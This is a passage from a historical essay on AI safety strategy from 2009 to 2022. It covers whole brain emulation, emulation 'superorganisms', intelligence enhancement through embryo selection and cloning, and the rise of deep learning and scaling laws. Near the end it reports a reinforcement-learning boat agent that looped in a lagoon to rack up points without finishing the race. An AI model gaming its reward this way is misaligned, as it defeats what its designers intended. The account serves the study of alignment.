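Sandberg and Bostrom had listed neuromorphic engineering among the benefits of emulation research, because partial results would be useful for pattern recognition and AI. For anyone who wanted emulation to come before AI for safety reasons, the usefulness of partial results for AI was the biggest problem with the plan.

Salamon explained in her talk that emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that all three also speed up brain-like (neuromorphic) AI. The part of the strategy she was least certain about was whether anyone could make emulation come first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the general problem a technology coupling, where work on one technology tends to produce another. If emulation is the best outcome, AI designed from first principles the second best, and neuromorphic AI the worst, then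 pushing for emulation may produce neuromorphic AI when leaving things alone would have produced AI designed from first principles.

He put neuromorphic AI last partly because it lacks an emulation's human motives and because its builders could copy tricks from the brain without understanding why they work, so they would have less idea of what the system might do.

People disagreed about how likely the leak was. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion saw no reason to expect neuromorphic AI before emulation. The commenter granted that understanding the brain would help somewhat, but thought getting from neurons to a brain-like AI should be about as hard as getting from transistors to any other kind of AI. The reply was that neurons, unlike transistors, are already optimized for building intelligence, that we have a working example to copy, and that some parts of the brain are much simpler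 than the whole. Sandberg and Randal Koene, who took part in the Oxford workshop, have also defended emulation on this point. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports their conclusion that emulation research won't necessarily reveal advances that help AI, because it doesn't depend so much on understanding the brain's algorithms.

That description fits a finished emulation, but the work leading up to one is less reassuring. The milestones in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap include emulations of a retina, a piece of visual cortex, an insect and a mouse. Each would give engineers working neural machinery to experiment on, years before anybody had emulated a person. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that the work needs some functional understanding, if only to know which data matter and whether a model is right. So the leak seems more likely than not, though it is unclear how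 much it would have helped AI.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an exception to this objection. If another group has already worked out the dangerous brain algorithms but hasn't yet turned them into an AI, an emulation project could add little dangerous information, and it might be worth racing to finish.

### Copies, competition and coercion

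Robin Hanson, an economist who also attended the Oxford workshop, had been writing since 1994 about how emulations would affect the economy. He argued that copying them would drive down wages. Suppose that renting the computer for one emulation costs $10 an hour, and that an emulated engineer can earn $50 an hour. The software's owner makes $40 an hour on each copy, so they run more copies. Wages fall and computer rents rise until an emulation earns just enough to pay for its hardware. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) summarised Hanson's results as showing that the economy might double every few weeks or less, while wages for most jobs fell below what a biological human needs to live.

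Shulman asked who would win in such a market. A person's productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, boredom and distraction. An employer could save an emulation at its most productive, run a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks of under an hour. Employers could also try different training methods, or the software equivalents of drugs and brain surgery, on thousands of copies, then keep the best performer and delete the rest.

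Most people would object to being deleted, but some wouldn't mind as long as another copy carried on, and others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related copies that are willing to die for the group's shared aims. If wages are at subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage lets superorganisms outbid everybody else for hardware, so an unregulated market would fill up with them.

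Countries would find it hard to opt out, because a country that banned superorganisms might within weeks fall behind one that allowed them. Shulman also imagined a war in which the side that strikes first wins but loses 90 percent of its population to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism would replace the lost copies on captured hardware.

The same properties could also help with coordination, so the paper isn't simply an argument against emulation. A government could staff its police and civil service with copies of one trusted person, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its values drifted. Two rival states could each contribute copies to joint inspection teams, restrict what the teams could report, and reset them regularly so that they carried no secrets home. These methods might make it possible to enforce treaties that human governments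 can't, but they might also make a permanent dictatorship possible. Shulman recommended choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully, since their character could determine what came later. Hanson replied at length in *Shulman On Superorgs*, describing the paper as an auxiliary argument for the Singularity Institute's belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

Emulations start with human values, but that may not make them safe. The safety case relies on someone being able to copy, reset and test them at will, and anyone with that power could also enslave or edit them. Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Bostrom added that an emulation might be good enough to do useful work before it was accurate enough to preserve a particular person's motives, and that even a faithful copy of a decent person might behave badly if offered the chance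 to rule the world. Ethical rules against experimenting on emulated people could slow careful teams and let less scrupulous ones get ahead.

Much therefore depends on who controls the computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that the danger of emulation depends partly on computer security. Developing the technology openly makes it safer if the machines that run emulations can be made secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They saw some reason to expect that the machines can be secured, and tentatively favoured open science and free software. This policy is in tension with Salamon's argument from lead time, because a project that publishes its code gives up the lead that was supposed to allow it thousands of years of thought.

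### One transition or two

In chapter 14 of his book, Bostrom compared developing AI first with developing emulation first. Humanity goes through one dangerous transition if AI comes first but two if emulation does, because somebody will still build AI later, and mature AI is the more powerful technology. The AI transition might be safer with fast and numerous emulations there to manage it, but the transition to emulation adds a risk of its own.

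Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first. Let *e* be the risk from the arrival of emulations, and *a* the risk from AI in a world that has survived it. Emulation first is safer when

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *a* < *r*.

Suppose that *r* is 30 percent and *e* is 10 percent. If emulations cut the risk from AI to 15 percent, the total risk is 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5 percent, which is lower than the 30 percent without them. If they cut it only to 25 percent, the total is 32.5 percent, which is higher. The break-even value of *a* is about 22 percent, so in this example emulations have to remove more than a quarter of the danger from AI to offset the danger they bring.

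The result depends heavily on how dangerous AI was to begin with. If emulations always halve the risk from AI, the condition becomes *e* < *r*/(2 − *r*).

| Risk if AI comes first | Highest acceptable risk from emulation, if emulations halve the AI risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% |

Bostrom therefore thought that emulating brains first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI, since someone who thinks the risk is small would see little gain in halving it.

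So far the example assumes that emulation really does come first. Say that a push for emulation succeeds with probability *q*, giving the total of 23.5 percent, and otherwise produces neuromorphic AI, with a risk of 40 percent. The push lowers the overall risk only if

23.5*q* + 40(1 − *q*) < 30,

which means that *q* must be above about 61 percent. With these numbers, emulation first is clearly the better world, and yet trying to bring it about is a bad bet unless the effort is more likely than not to work. (All the numbers are invented, and a push that changed nothing at all would do neither good nor harm.)

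Some people expected emulation to bring a slower and more manageable transition than AI, because emulations would use computing power less efficiently and would at first be faster than humans without being much cleverer. Bostrom wasn't convinced, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to this part of his book, also doubts this. The guide warns against brittle arguments too, which seems right for an argument with this many steps.

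### Where opinion stood in 2014

The enthusiasm of the 2009 workshop had faded by then. Participants in the workshop that followed the 2011 Summit put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14 percent if AI came first. If every other outcome counts as a loss, *r* is 86 percent, and by the formula above emulation would be worth having even if its own arrival carried a 75 percent risk. The group nevertheless guessed that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech". The deciding factor was that accelerating it would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner, which they thought was worse.

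Opinion was divided on whether emulation would come first. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked participants at a January 2011 conference in Oxford what the first human-level machine would be like. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 expected something completely artificial. The median estimate for when a human-level machine would have an even chance of existing was 2050. The group was small and self-selected, and the split is statistically indistinguishable from an even one. Shulman thought that emulation probably wouldn't come first.

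AI researchers outside this circle hardly considered emulation. Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed several groups about which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46 percent of the participants from AGI conferences chose emulation, while none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI did.

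In 2014, Bostrom thought the total risk of developing emulation first was very unclear, and he saw the chance that emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI as a reason against pushing for it. He thought the push made most sense for someone who had little hope of solving alignment directly, wasn't too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition from emulation to AI, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default. He also noted that emulation required many laborious preliminary steps and was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so speeding it up would matter mainly if AI came late.

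Few people can have met all those conditions. In his list the year before, Muehlhauser had asked for faithful emulations that didn't first enable dangerous neuromorphic AGI, but it's hard to see how anyone could have guaranteed that when every other laboratory was free to use the same microscopes, computers and brain models. Embryo selection, which Bostrom and Shulman were also studying by then, at least didn't require anyone to publish how the brain works.

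## 2009 to 2014: Plans to raise human intelligence first

Roko's *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation* (2009) proposed making people smarter to lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. Roko, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, posted it there on 15 June, and it drew 244 comments. It built on earlier writing about the same idea by Anders Sandberg, co-author of the emulation roadmap.

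Roko wanted to raise everybody's intelligence, not just that of AI researchers. In the scenario he and his readers discussed, 30 extra IQ points for one person would make little difference, but 30 points for the whole population would save the world. He called AGI a massive commons problem. He argued that it takes a lot of intelligence to see the danger, so few people will see it, and those few will get little money or help. Unless that changes, he thought, even a thousand years would be too short. On this argument, enhancement would help mainly by getting the public and governments to take the problem seriously, which is closer to coordination than to alignment.

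Nick Bostrom had made a narrower proposal to look for ways to enhance research scientists. There are so many of them that even a small average gain would add up to a lot of research. One reader doubted that extra intelligence makes much difference among people who are already clever enough to do science. Another replied by citing the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who had followed a group of mathematically gifted children for 35 years. All had scored in the top 1 percent, but the top quarter of the group earned about twice as many doctorates and patents as the bottom quarter, and got tenure at leading American universities about six times as often. The difference in tenure might only reflect who is better at winning competitions. The difference in patents is harder to dismiss, though none of this proves that raising intelligence with a drug or a gene would have the same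 effect.

The economic argument was also that small gains would add up. If everybody became 1 percent smarter, nobody would notice much in daily life, but the economy might grow by a few percent and governments might make fewer mistakes. Most of the benefit from each person's gain would go to other people, so someone who doesn't particularly want to be smarter might prefer that everybody else take the drug and risk the side effects.

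### The objections of 2009

Many readers thought that smarter people would just get better at defending what they already believed. Roko answered with data in a second post. Richard Lynn, John Harvey and Helmuth Nyborg had found more atheism in countries with higher average test scores. Heiner Rindermann, whose work Sandberg had suggested, had found better government in those countries. Keith Stanovich and Richard West had found that intelligent people avoid some common errors of reasoning, though far from all of them.

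This is weak evidence. Lynn's national averages often rest on poor samples, and good government could raise test scores as easily as the reverse. Stanovich and West even titled their paper *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*. When a reader asked, Roko admitted he hadn't looked for evidence against his view. He said he would be much more careful if anybody were about to act on it.

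Readers also worried that smarter people would be better at building dangerous things. One thought that the most pressing risks come from fairly intelligent, well-meaning people, so having more of them would add to the danger. Another pointed out that 30 extra IQ points for everyone could bring AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Someone replied that the great deliberate disasters of the past, such as genocides, mostly happened because societies allowed them, and that smarter societies might be better at preventing them. People still disagree about whether enhancement would raise or lower the risk overall, and an advocate of enhancement sets out the arguments on each side in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) and *HIA and X-risk part 2*.

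Supporters of enhancement had a general reply, the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed. Anyone who thinks more intelligence would be bad, but doesn't think less would be good, has to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. One reader's explanation was that society has adapted to the present level, so a sudden change in either direction does harm until everything adjusts. That seems right, but it applies only to the adjustment period.

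The test is less useful against the worry about AI, because it is quite easy to argue that lower intelligence would be safer. People who aren't clever enough to build an AGI can't build one by accident. A person can believe that both less intelligence and much more would be safer, and two years later Wei Dai argued for almost exactly that.

### Wei Dai's thresholds

Wei Dai began his 2011 essay by assuming that humanity will eventually want at least one Friendly superintelligence, made either from scratch or by improving human minds. Like Yudkowsky, he doubted that a world with nothing smarter than a human could last. Which approach to try first depended mostly on how hard Friendly AI was to build. If it required at least ten people with an IQ of 200, for example, there was little point in trying to build it yet.

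Test makers scale IQ to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow the normal curve even at the extremes (nobody knows whether they do), about one person in 20 million has an IQ of 180, which is what Wei Dai meant by von Neumann's level. Fewer than one in 70 billion would have an IQ of 200, so in his example the team doesn't exist.

His threshold argument compares two minimum levels of ability, *U* for building an unfriendly superintelligence and *F* for building a Friendly one. Building a Friendly one requires solving the same engineering problem and also getting the goals right, so *F* can't be lower than *U*. Builders whose ability lies between *U* and *F* can build only an unfriendly one. Wei Dai thought the present population would probably fail to build a Friendly AI even with unlimited money.

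His point that it would be a coincidence if the two were equal shows only that *F* is above *U*, not by how much. If the gap were a couple of IQ points, the smartest people alive might reach both. His argument therefore depends mostly on his intuition that we have only just reached *U*.

The inverted U, his other argument, is about accidents. Let *b*(*i*) be the chance that builders of ability *i* manage to make a superintelligence at all, and *s*(*i*) the chance that it is safe if they do. The chance of an accidental disaster is then

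*b*(*i*) × (1 − *s*(*i*)).

As ability increases, the first factor rises and the second falls, so their product is small at both ends and large somewhere in the middle. Some invented numbers illustrate this.

| Builders' ability | Chance they build it | Chance it is unsafe if they do | Chance of accidental disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below today's | 2% | 99% | 2% |
| Today's | 50% | 95% | 48% |
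| Somewhat higher | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Much higher | 99% | 10% | 10% |

In this example, a modest enhancement makes things worse, because the new builders succeed more often but aren't careful or clever enough to do so safely. Only a large enhancement helps. Roko's plan to make everyone somewhat smarter would be a mistake, while a plan to produce people like von Neumann might work. If the peak were a little further to the left, both plans would help. Wei Dai didn't say exactly where the peak was, and it's hard to see how anyone could have measured it.

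Enhanced people would also join the existing researchers rather than replace them, so everybody now in the dangerous range could still build an AI. His proposal therefore needed the delay to AI work as well as the cloning or embryo selection. He mentioned drugs, brain surgery, and emulation followed by enhancement in software as other versions of the strategy. He also thought that if an enhancement project went wrong, human values would be more likely to have at least some influence on what came afterwards. He granted that any of this would have public relations problems, but thought every strategy did.

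Yudkowsky had argued in his 2006 chapter that working on Friendly AI does no harm if AI turns out to be much harder than enhancement. A commenter under the essay replied that this overlooks the case where unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder. In that case, the commenter argued, trying to build Friendly AI takes people and money away from enhancement and may help somebody else build unfriendly AI first.

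A sceptic asked for evidence that researchers as able as von Neumann, if they built an AGI, would be even twice as likely to make it Friendly as merely very intelligent researchers would, but nobody had any. The answer was that if such people couldn't attempt it safely, they would presumably realise this and look for a more indirect route, such as making still smarter people. That assumes they would be at least as rational as the commenters. Von Neumann himself helped to design the atomic bomb, so it isn't obvious that people as able as him would be reluctant to build something dangerous.

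Others discussed what to do before uploads or enhanced humans arrived. One person suggested that some organisation should plan how to use them, for example by writing better textbooks on Friendly AI for them. That person thought this wasn't yet a top priority but would clearly be one in another twenty years. Somebody also asked whether researchers should avoid topics that are equally useful for unfriendly AI. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, looked safe by that standard, but work on reasoning under logical uncertainty did not.

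### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser responded in the post containing his 2013 list of options. He gave five considerations about intelligence amplification and his opinion of each, and warned that others at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with some of what he wrote.

Muehlhauser first addressed Wei Dai's threshold argument, that perhaps only a large team with IQs above 200 could build a Friendly AI, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly one given a few more decades, lots of computing power, and trial and error. He doubted this, and thought people in the 130 to 170 range could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against people building an unfriendly AI, which is easier. If they failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill. He wasn't confident that either keeps improving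 with IQ above about 140, because he knew too many very intelligent people with foolish ideas about AI, including some who would be happy with one that maximised a mathematical measure of complexity.

Muehlhauser also claimed that atheism keeps rising with IQ above 140, which he thought was a good sign. A reader checked the article he had linked and found that it showed only that the most eminent scientists are less religious than other scientists. Muehlhauser explained that he had linked only some of his evidence because tracking down the rest would have taken hours.

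His estimate of 50 to 150 years matters more than he acknowledged. It assumes a world without a race, and he was writing because there might be one. If AGI is less than 50 years away, ordinary researchers are too slow even by his own figures, and faster thinkers would be valuable even if slower ones could eventually finish the job. Mistakes matter too, because there may be only one try. Another reader thought the useful comparison was how often a team with IQs of 150 would wrongly believe it had a Friendly AI, compared with a team with IQs of 200.

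Muehlhauser's second consideration was that safety researchers could gain on everybody else by keeping an enhancement technique to themselves. He thought this looked "awfully hard", unless the technique had a terrible drawback, such as a 10 percent chance of cancer. A few people devoted to Friendly AI might accept that risk when most AI researchers wouldn't. A commenter suggested that MIRI could offer to pay for its employees to have more intelligent children using reproductive technologies.

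The third decided the matter for him. Any powerful method would spread widely and speed up economic growth and science in general. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that worlds with slower growth have a better chance of getting Friendly AI. He admitted that he had recently read some economic news with glee, then remembered that by his own reasoning it was bad.

This argument requires more than a general acceleration of research. If enhancement doubled the speed of all research, then in Carlsmith's terms the frontier *C* and the safety range *S* would go through the same values in half the time, and *C* would overtake *S* only if it was going to anyway. Faster progress does harm if safety work depends on something that doesn't speed up, such as the time governments need to react, or if AI research gains more from extra talent than safety research does. Either could be true, but so could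 the opposite. One commenter had considered the same worry about growth and concluded that he had no clue whether growth was good for the far future.

Fourth, enhancement might improve people's rationality and philosophical ability, so that more of them recognised the danger and acted sensibly. This is close to Roko's hope. Muehlhauser wasn't convinced that the effect would be large, for the same reasons he had doubted the threshold argument. He was more interested in whether people could learn these skills. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to MIRI, planned to find out but needed to grow a lot first. A reader thought enhancement and training would work well together, because a pill that added 50 points to everybody's IQ wouldn't make the world more rational by itself but would make people better students.

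The fifth came from Carl Shulman, who suggested that enhanced people might rely more on understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge when they develop AI. Salamon had claimed the same advantage for emulations. Muehlhauser agreed with Shulman but expected the effect to be too small to change the outcome.

### How much embryo selection could deliver

Neither Wei Dai nor Muehlhauser calculated how much smarter the children would be. A few weeks after Muehlhauser's post, MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced a preprint that provided estimates. Shulman had written it with Bostrom while a research fellow at MIRI. The paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), examined how well the method could work, how soon, and how it might affect society.

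Embryo selection adds a step to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several of a woman's eggs, takes one or a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA. Clinics already did this to avoid diseases caused by a single gene. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so to select for intelligence, a clinic would add up the estimated effects into one predicted score per embryo, called a polygenic score, and implant the embryo that scored highest.

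The expected gain over choosing an embryo at random is

*G* = *E*<sub>*n*</sub> × *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos, and *E*<sub>*n*</sub> is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal curve. To find *E*<sub>*n*</sub>, write *Φ*(*x*) for the chance that one draw falls below *x*, and *φ*(*x*) for the height of the curve at *x*. All *n* draws fall below *x* with probability *Φ*(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the maximum, and its average is

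*E*<sub>*n*</sub> = ∫ *x* *n* *φ*(*x*) *Φ*(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*.

This comes to 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Shulman and Bostrom used 7.5 IQ points for *σ*. One way to get this number is to assume that inherited variants, adding up independently, account for half of the variance in IQ. The population variance is 15<sup>2</sup> = 225, so the genetic part is 112.5. About half of that, 56.25, is among siblings, and its square root is 7.5. Choosing the best of ten embryos then gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their table, explains that the table came from a simulation of ten million couples. It adds that the gap between the lowest and highest of ten siblings would be about 23 points.

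In practice *σ* depends on the predictor. If a score explains a share *R*<sup>2</sup> of the differences in IQ in the population, and works equally well within families, then

*σ* = 15 × √(*R*<sup>2</sup>/2).

| Share of IQ differences the score explains | *σ* | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 33% | 6.1 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
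| 3.5% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

The gain from selection is proportional to the square root of the variance the score explains, so a score that explains a quarter as much still gives half the gain. Each additional embryo adds less than the one before, and going from ten to a hundred increases the gain by only about 60 percent.

In 2013, the year of the preprint, a LessWrong commenter estimated that the best of ten would gain less than 3 points with the results of a new genetic study by Rietveld and colleagues, and expected bigger studies to multiply this several times within the decade. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, puts the gain at about 3 points with the best score of 2016, and at 9 points with the best possible score based on common genetic variants. (According to a later essay, *How to Make Superbabies*, ten embryos now give about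 6 points.)

All these gains assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but often it doesn't. A typical IVF cycle yields around five embryos. The best one may not survive freezing, and the next best may fail to implant or be miscarried. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* includes these losses, using records from two groups of IVF patients, the gain from the 2016 score falls to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

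Even a gain of 11.5 points would fall far short of what Wei Dai wanted. If couples were so able that their children would average an IQ of 125 without selection, roughly one child in 90,000 would reach 180 on the assumptions behind the 7.5-point figure. Choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect predictor would raise that to about one in 13,000. Ten researchers with an IQ of 180 would then require some 130,000 selected babies, and these estimates assume a normal curve, which may be inaccurate so far from the average. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over the next 50 years, though larger effects could build up over several generations.

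Cloning, the other method in Wei Dai's proposal, needs no predictor at all. The donor's IQ shows that the genes work, but part of any exceptional score is due to upbringing and luck, which a clone doesn't inherit. The expected IQ of a clone is

100 + *H* × (donor's IQ − 100),

where *H* is the share of differences in IQ due to genes of every kind. With a donor at 180, an *H* of 0.8 gives 164 and an *H* of 0.6 gives 148. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* has a similar range, 45 to 60 points above average for clones of the best donors in the world. That is far more than embryo selection can do in one generation, and a thousand such clones would include some well above their own average. But human cloning is illegal in many countries, at least one parent would have no genetic link to the child, and as far as anyone knows nobody has ever done it.

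### Selecting again and again

Shulman had described a much more powerful method in 2009, according to *iterated embryo selection*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference page named after it. He and Bostrom developed it in their paper. The idea is to breed several generations in the laboratory before anybody is born:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the best predicted scores.
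2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which would take six months or less.
3. Fertilise the new eggs with the new sperm to make another set of embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then implant an embryo.

Mennen, in *Iterated Embryo Selection*, describes starting with stem cells from several different donors, which gives the process more variation to work with.

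Each round builds on the last because both parents of the new embryos have already gone through selection. If each parent gained 11.5 points, their offspring start 11.5 points higher on average, and the best of ten gains about as much again. Five rounds would add at most 58 points, and ten rounds at most 115. The actual gains would be smaller because the embryos come to share more of the same variants, which reduces the spread among siblings. Even the weak predictor of 2016 would give up to 30 points in ten rounds. Ten rounds take about five years, compared with about 250 years for ten human generations.

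Nobody could do step 2 with human cells in 2014, although Shulman and Bostrom thought the technology was progressing rapidly. Inbreeding would also bring harmful recessive genes together unless the project started with many donors or used some of its selection to remove them. The first embryos would be very expensive, so a project would want to spread the cost over many children, who would be more closely related to one another than to the people raising them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* mentions crossing the final embryos with a parent's own cells to restore the family link, but this undoes most of the selection.

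Public opinion was also against it. In surveys, only 13 to 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that IVF had been similarly unpopular, but approval rose dramatically after the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. They thought a successful demonstration might do the same for iterated selection. But someone would have to try it first, and it makes far bigger changes than IVF did.

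Even if the method worked, no one knows what a person 100 points above the present average would be like, or whether a score fitted to ordinary people would still predict anything that far from the average. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, includes enhancement both as a way that could prepare people for superintelligence and as a path to superintelligence with existential risks of its own. Bostrom's book came out in 2014. If a team had been able to begin ten rounds of selection that year, the embryos would have been ready in about 2019, and the children would turn twenty around 2040.

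## 2012 to 2022: Deep learning changes the expected order of arrival

In 2014 it was still reasonable to hope that enhanced children would grow up before anyone built AGI. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom had asked researchers when there would be a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence existed. The median answer was 2040, about when the first children from iterated embryo selection might have turned twenty. Deep learning weakened that hope over the following decade because it made it possible to build AI with a lot of data and computing power but very little understanding of intelligence.

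A deep learning system is a neural network, a program with many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights start out random. To train the network, programmers give it an example, measure its error *L*, and move every weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

*w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

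where *η* is a small step size. After enough steps the network may be able to recognise a cat or finish a sentence, although nobody has written down how to do either.

The units in a neural network are a crude imitation of neurons from the 1940s, and little of the later progress depended on new findings about the brain. This made emulation less likely to come first, because that would require AI researchers to have enough hardware but lack some crucial idea for decades. Deep learning suggested that they might not need such an idea.

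### Image recognition, 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Given five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. The network learned which features to look for during this training, whereas rival teams had designed their programs' features by hand.

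The result had little visible effect on safety plans at first. A year later, none of the six options on Muehlhauser's list concerned such networks, and a program that labels photographs is a long way from AGI. Doubts lasted for years. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported an analysis by the data scientist Sarah Constantin, who thought deep learning had broken the earlier trend in image and speech recognition but not in strategy games or language. She also argued that performance rose at most in proportion to processing power. The newsletter quoted JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense, as seeing "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

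### AlphaGo, 2016

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for a program to win by checking them all, so DeepMind trained one network to suggest promising moves, first by predicting the moves of strong human players and then by playing against earlier versions of itself. A second network estimated who was winning. The program searched ahead mainly along the moves that these networks rated highly.

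MIRI's researchers saw no large conceptual advance in AlphaGo, and this worried them more than an advance would have. They concluded in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that AGI probably required fewer breakthroughs than they had thought, because existing techniques had met "surprisingly few obstacles" on a task so hard for humans. On average, staff now gave AGI before 2035 a moderately higher probability. But as a group they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not existing by then, so AlphaGo had not convinced them that a twenty-year plan would come too late.

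In a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, Yudkowsky predicted that people would remain about as uncertain about when AGI would arrive "until very near the end", because after each breakthrough nobody would know how many more were needed. Anyone who waited for certainty would act too late to help much. Waiting is especially harmful for enhancement because it takes so long to pay off, but that long timeline also makes AGI more likely to arrive before it does.

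### The scaling laws and GPT-3, 2019 to 2020

A language model is a neural network that programmers train to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss, *L*, measures how badly it predicts. In 2019 a team at OpenAI, several of whom later founded Anthropic, compared models of many sizes and found that loss falls smoothly as the computing power used in training, *C*, rises. The relation they published was roughly

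*L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>.

Ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 11 percent (a factor of 10<sup>−0.05</sup>), and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, and the computing power that went into the largest models was growing tenfold a year. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* recalls that these results partly justified training GPT-3. Many at the company have believed ever since that very rapid progress was quite likely, though in 2019 they still thought that logical reasoning, long-term memory, or learning from images as well as text might be "walls".

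The scaling law predicts a model's loss but not its abilities, so people had to build larger models to find out what they could do. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. After seeing a few examples in its input, it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task, so language was no longer an exception to the trend.

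In his talk *Human Level AI by 2030?*, Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had helped to find the scaling laws, concluded that AI was progressing "because it's very easy". He explained that developers were mostly adding resources, and that scaling up was replacing complex algorithms. He joked that the next year's version of the talk would advise people to buy canned goods. He had been giving versions of it since 2019, and around 2021 it was still titled "Scaling Laws, GPT-3, and Self-Supervision".

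Not everyone thought that GPT-3 was on the way to general intelligence. In a written exchange in 2021 with Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, Yudkowsky saw it as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo replied that memorising patterns and understanding lie on a continuum, because a system that has to store more and more patterns does better if it works out what produces them. He conceded that he was arguing after the fact, since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models. Yudkowsky answered that one can accept this and still doubt that this type of network can get far enough along the continuum, as earlier types had got stuck.

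The dependence on computing power also made coordination look more practical. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought a ban on AI would need military threats against former allies, because so many countries would profit from the chips. Carl Shulman agreed that it would be much harder than banning chemical weapons. But he pointed out that if AI needs huge amounts of computing, it would rely on the most advanced chips, which all depend on one supply chain and a single maker of lithography machines, ASML. He thought that if that capacity were lost, the world would take between two and ten years to rebuild it. Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards this view, though he worried that other countries would copy the supply chain.

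### Systems to experiment on

Deep learning gave alignment researchers systems that they could train, watch and try to fix. MIRI had mostly studied the mathematics of agents that nobody could build yet. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly, and it scored about 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race. People could now watch a video of an old worry, that a system would pursue its goal as written instead of as meant.

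The following year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to avoid writing the goal down at all. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They then trained a second network to give each clip a score *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*r*(B) − *r*(A)</sup>),

and trained the robot to move in ways that earned high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion.

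A student could get a result like this in months and publish it at a machine learning conference, and funders could see what they were paying for. Enhancement offered no such quick results, because it takes decades to find out whether selected embryos become better alignment researchers. After the 2017 meeting of NIPS, the largest such conference, the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna had the sense that near-term AI safety was now mainstream, according to a MIRI newsletter republished by the Future of Life Institute.

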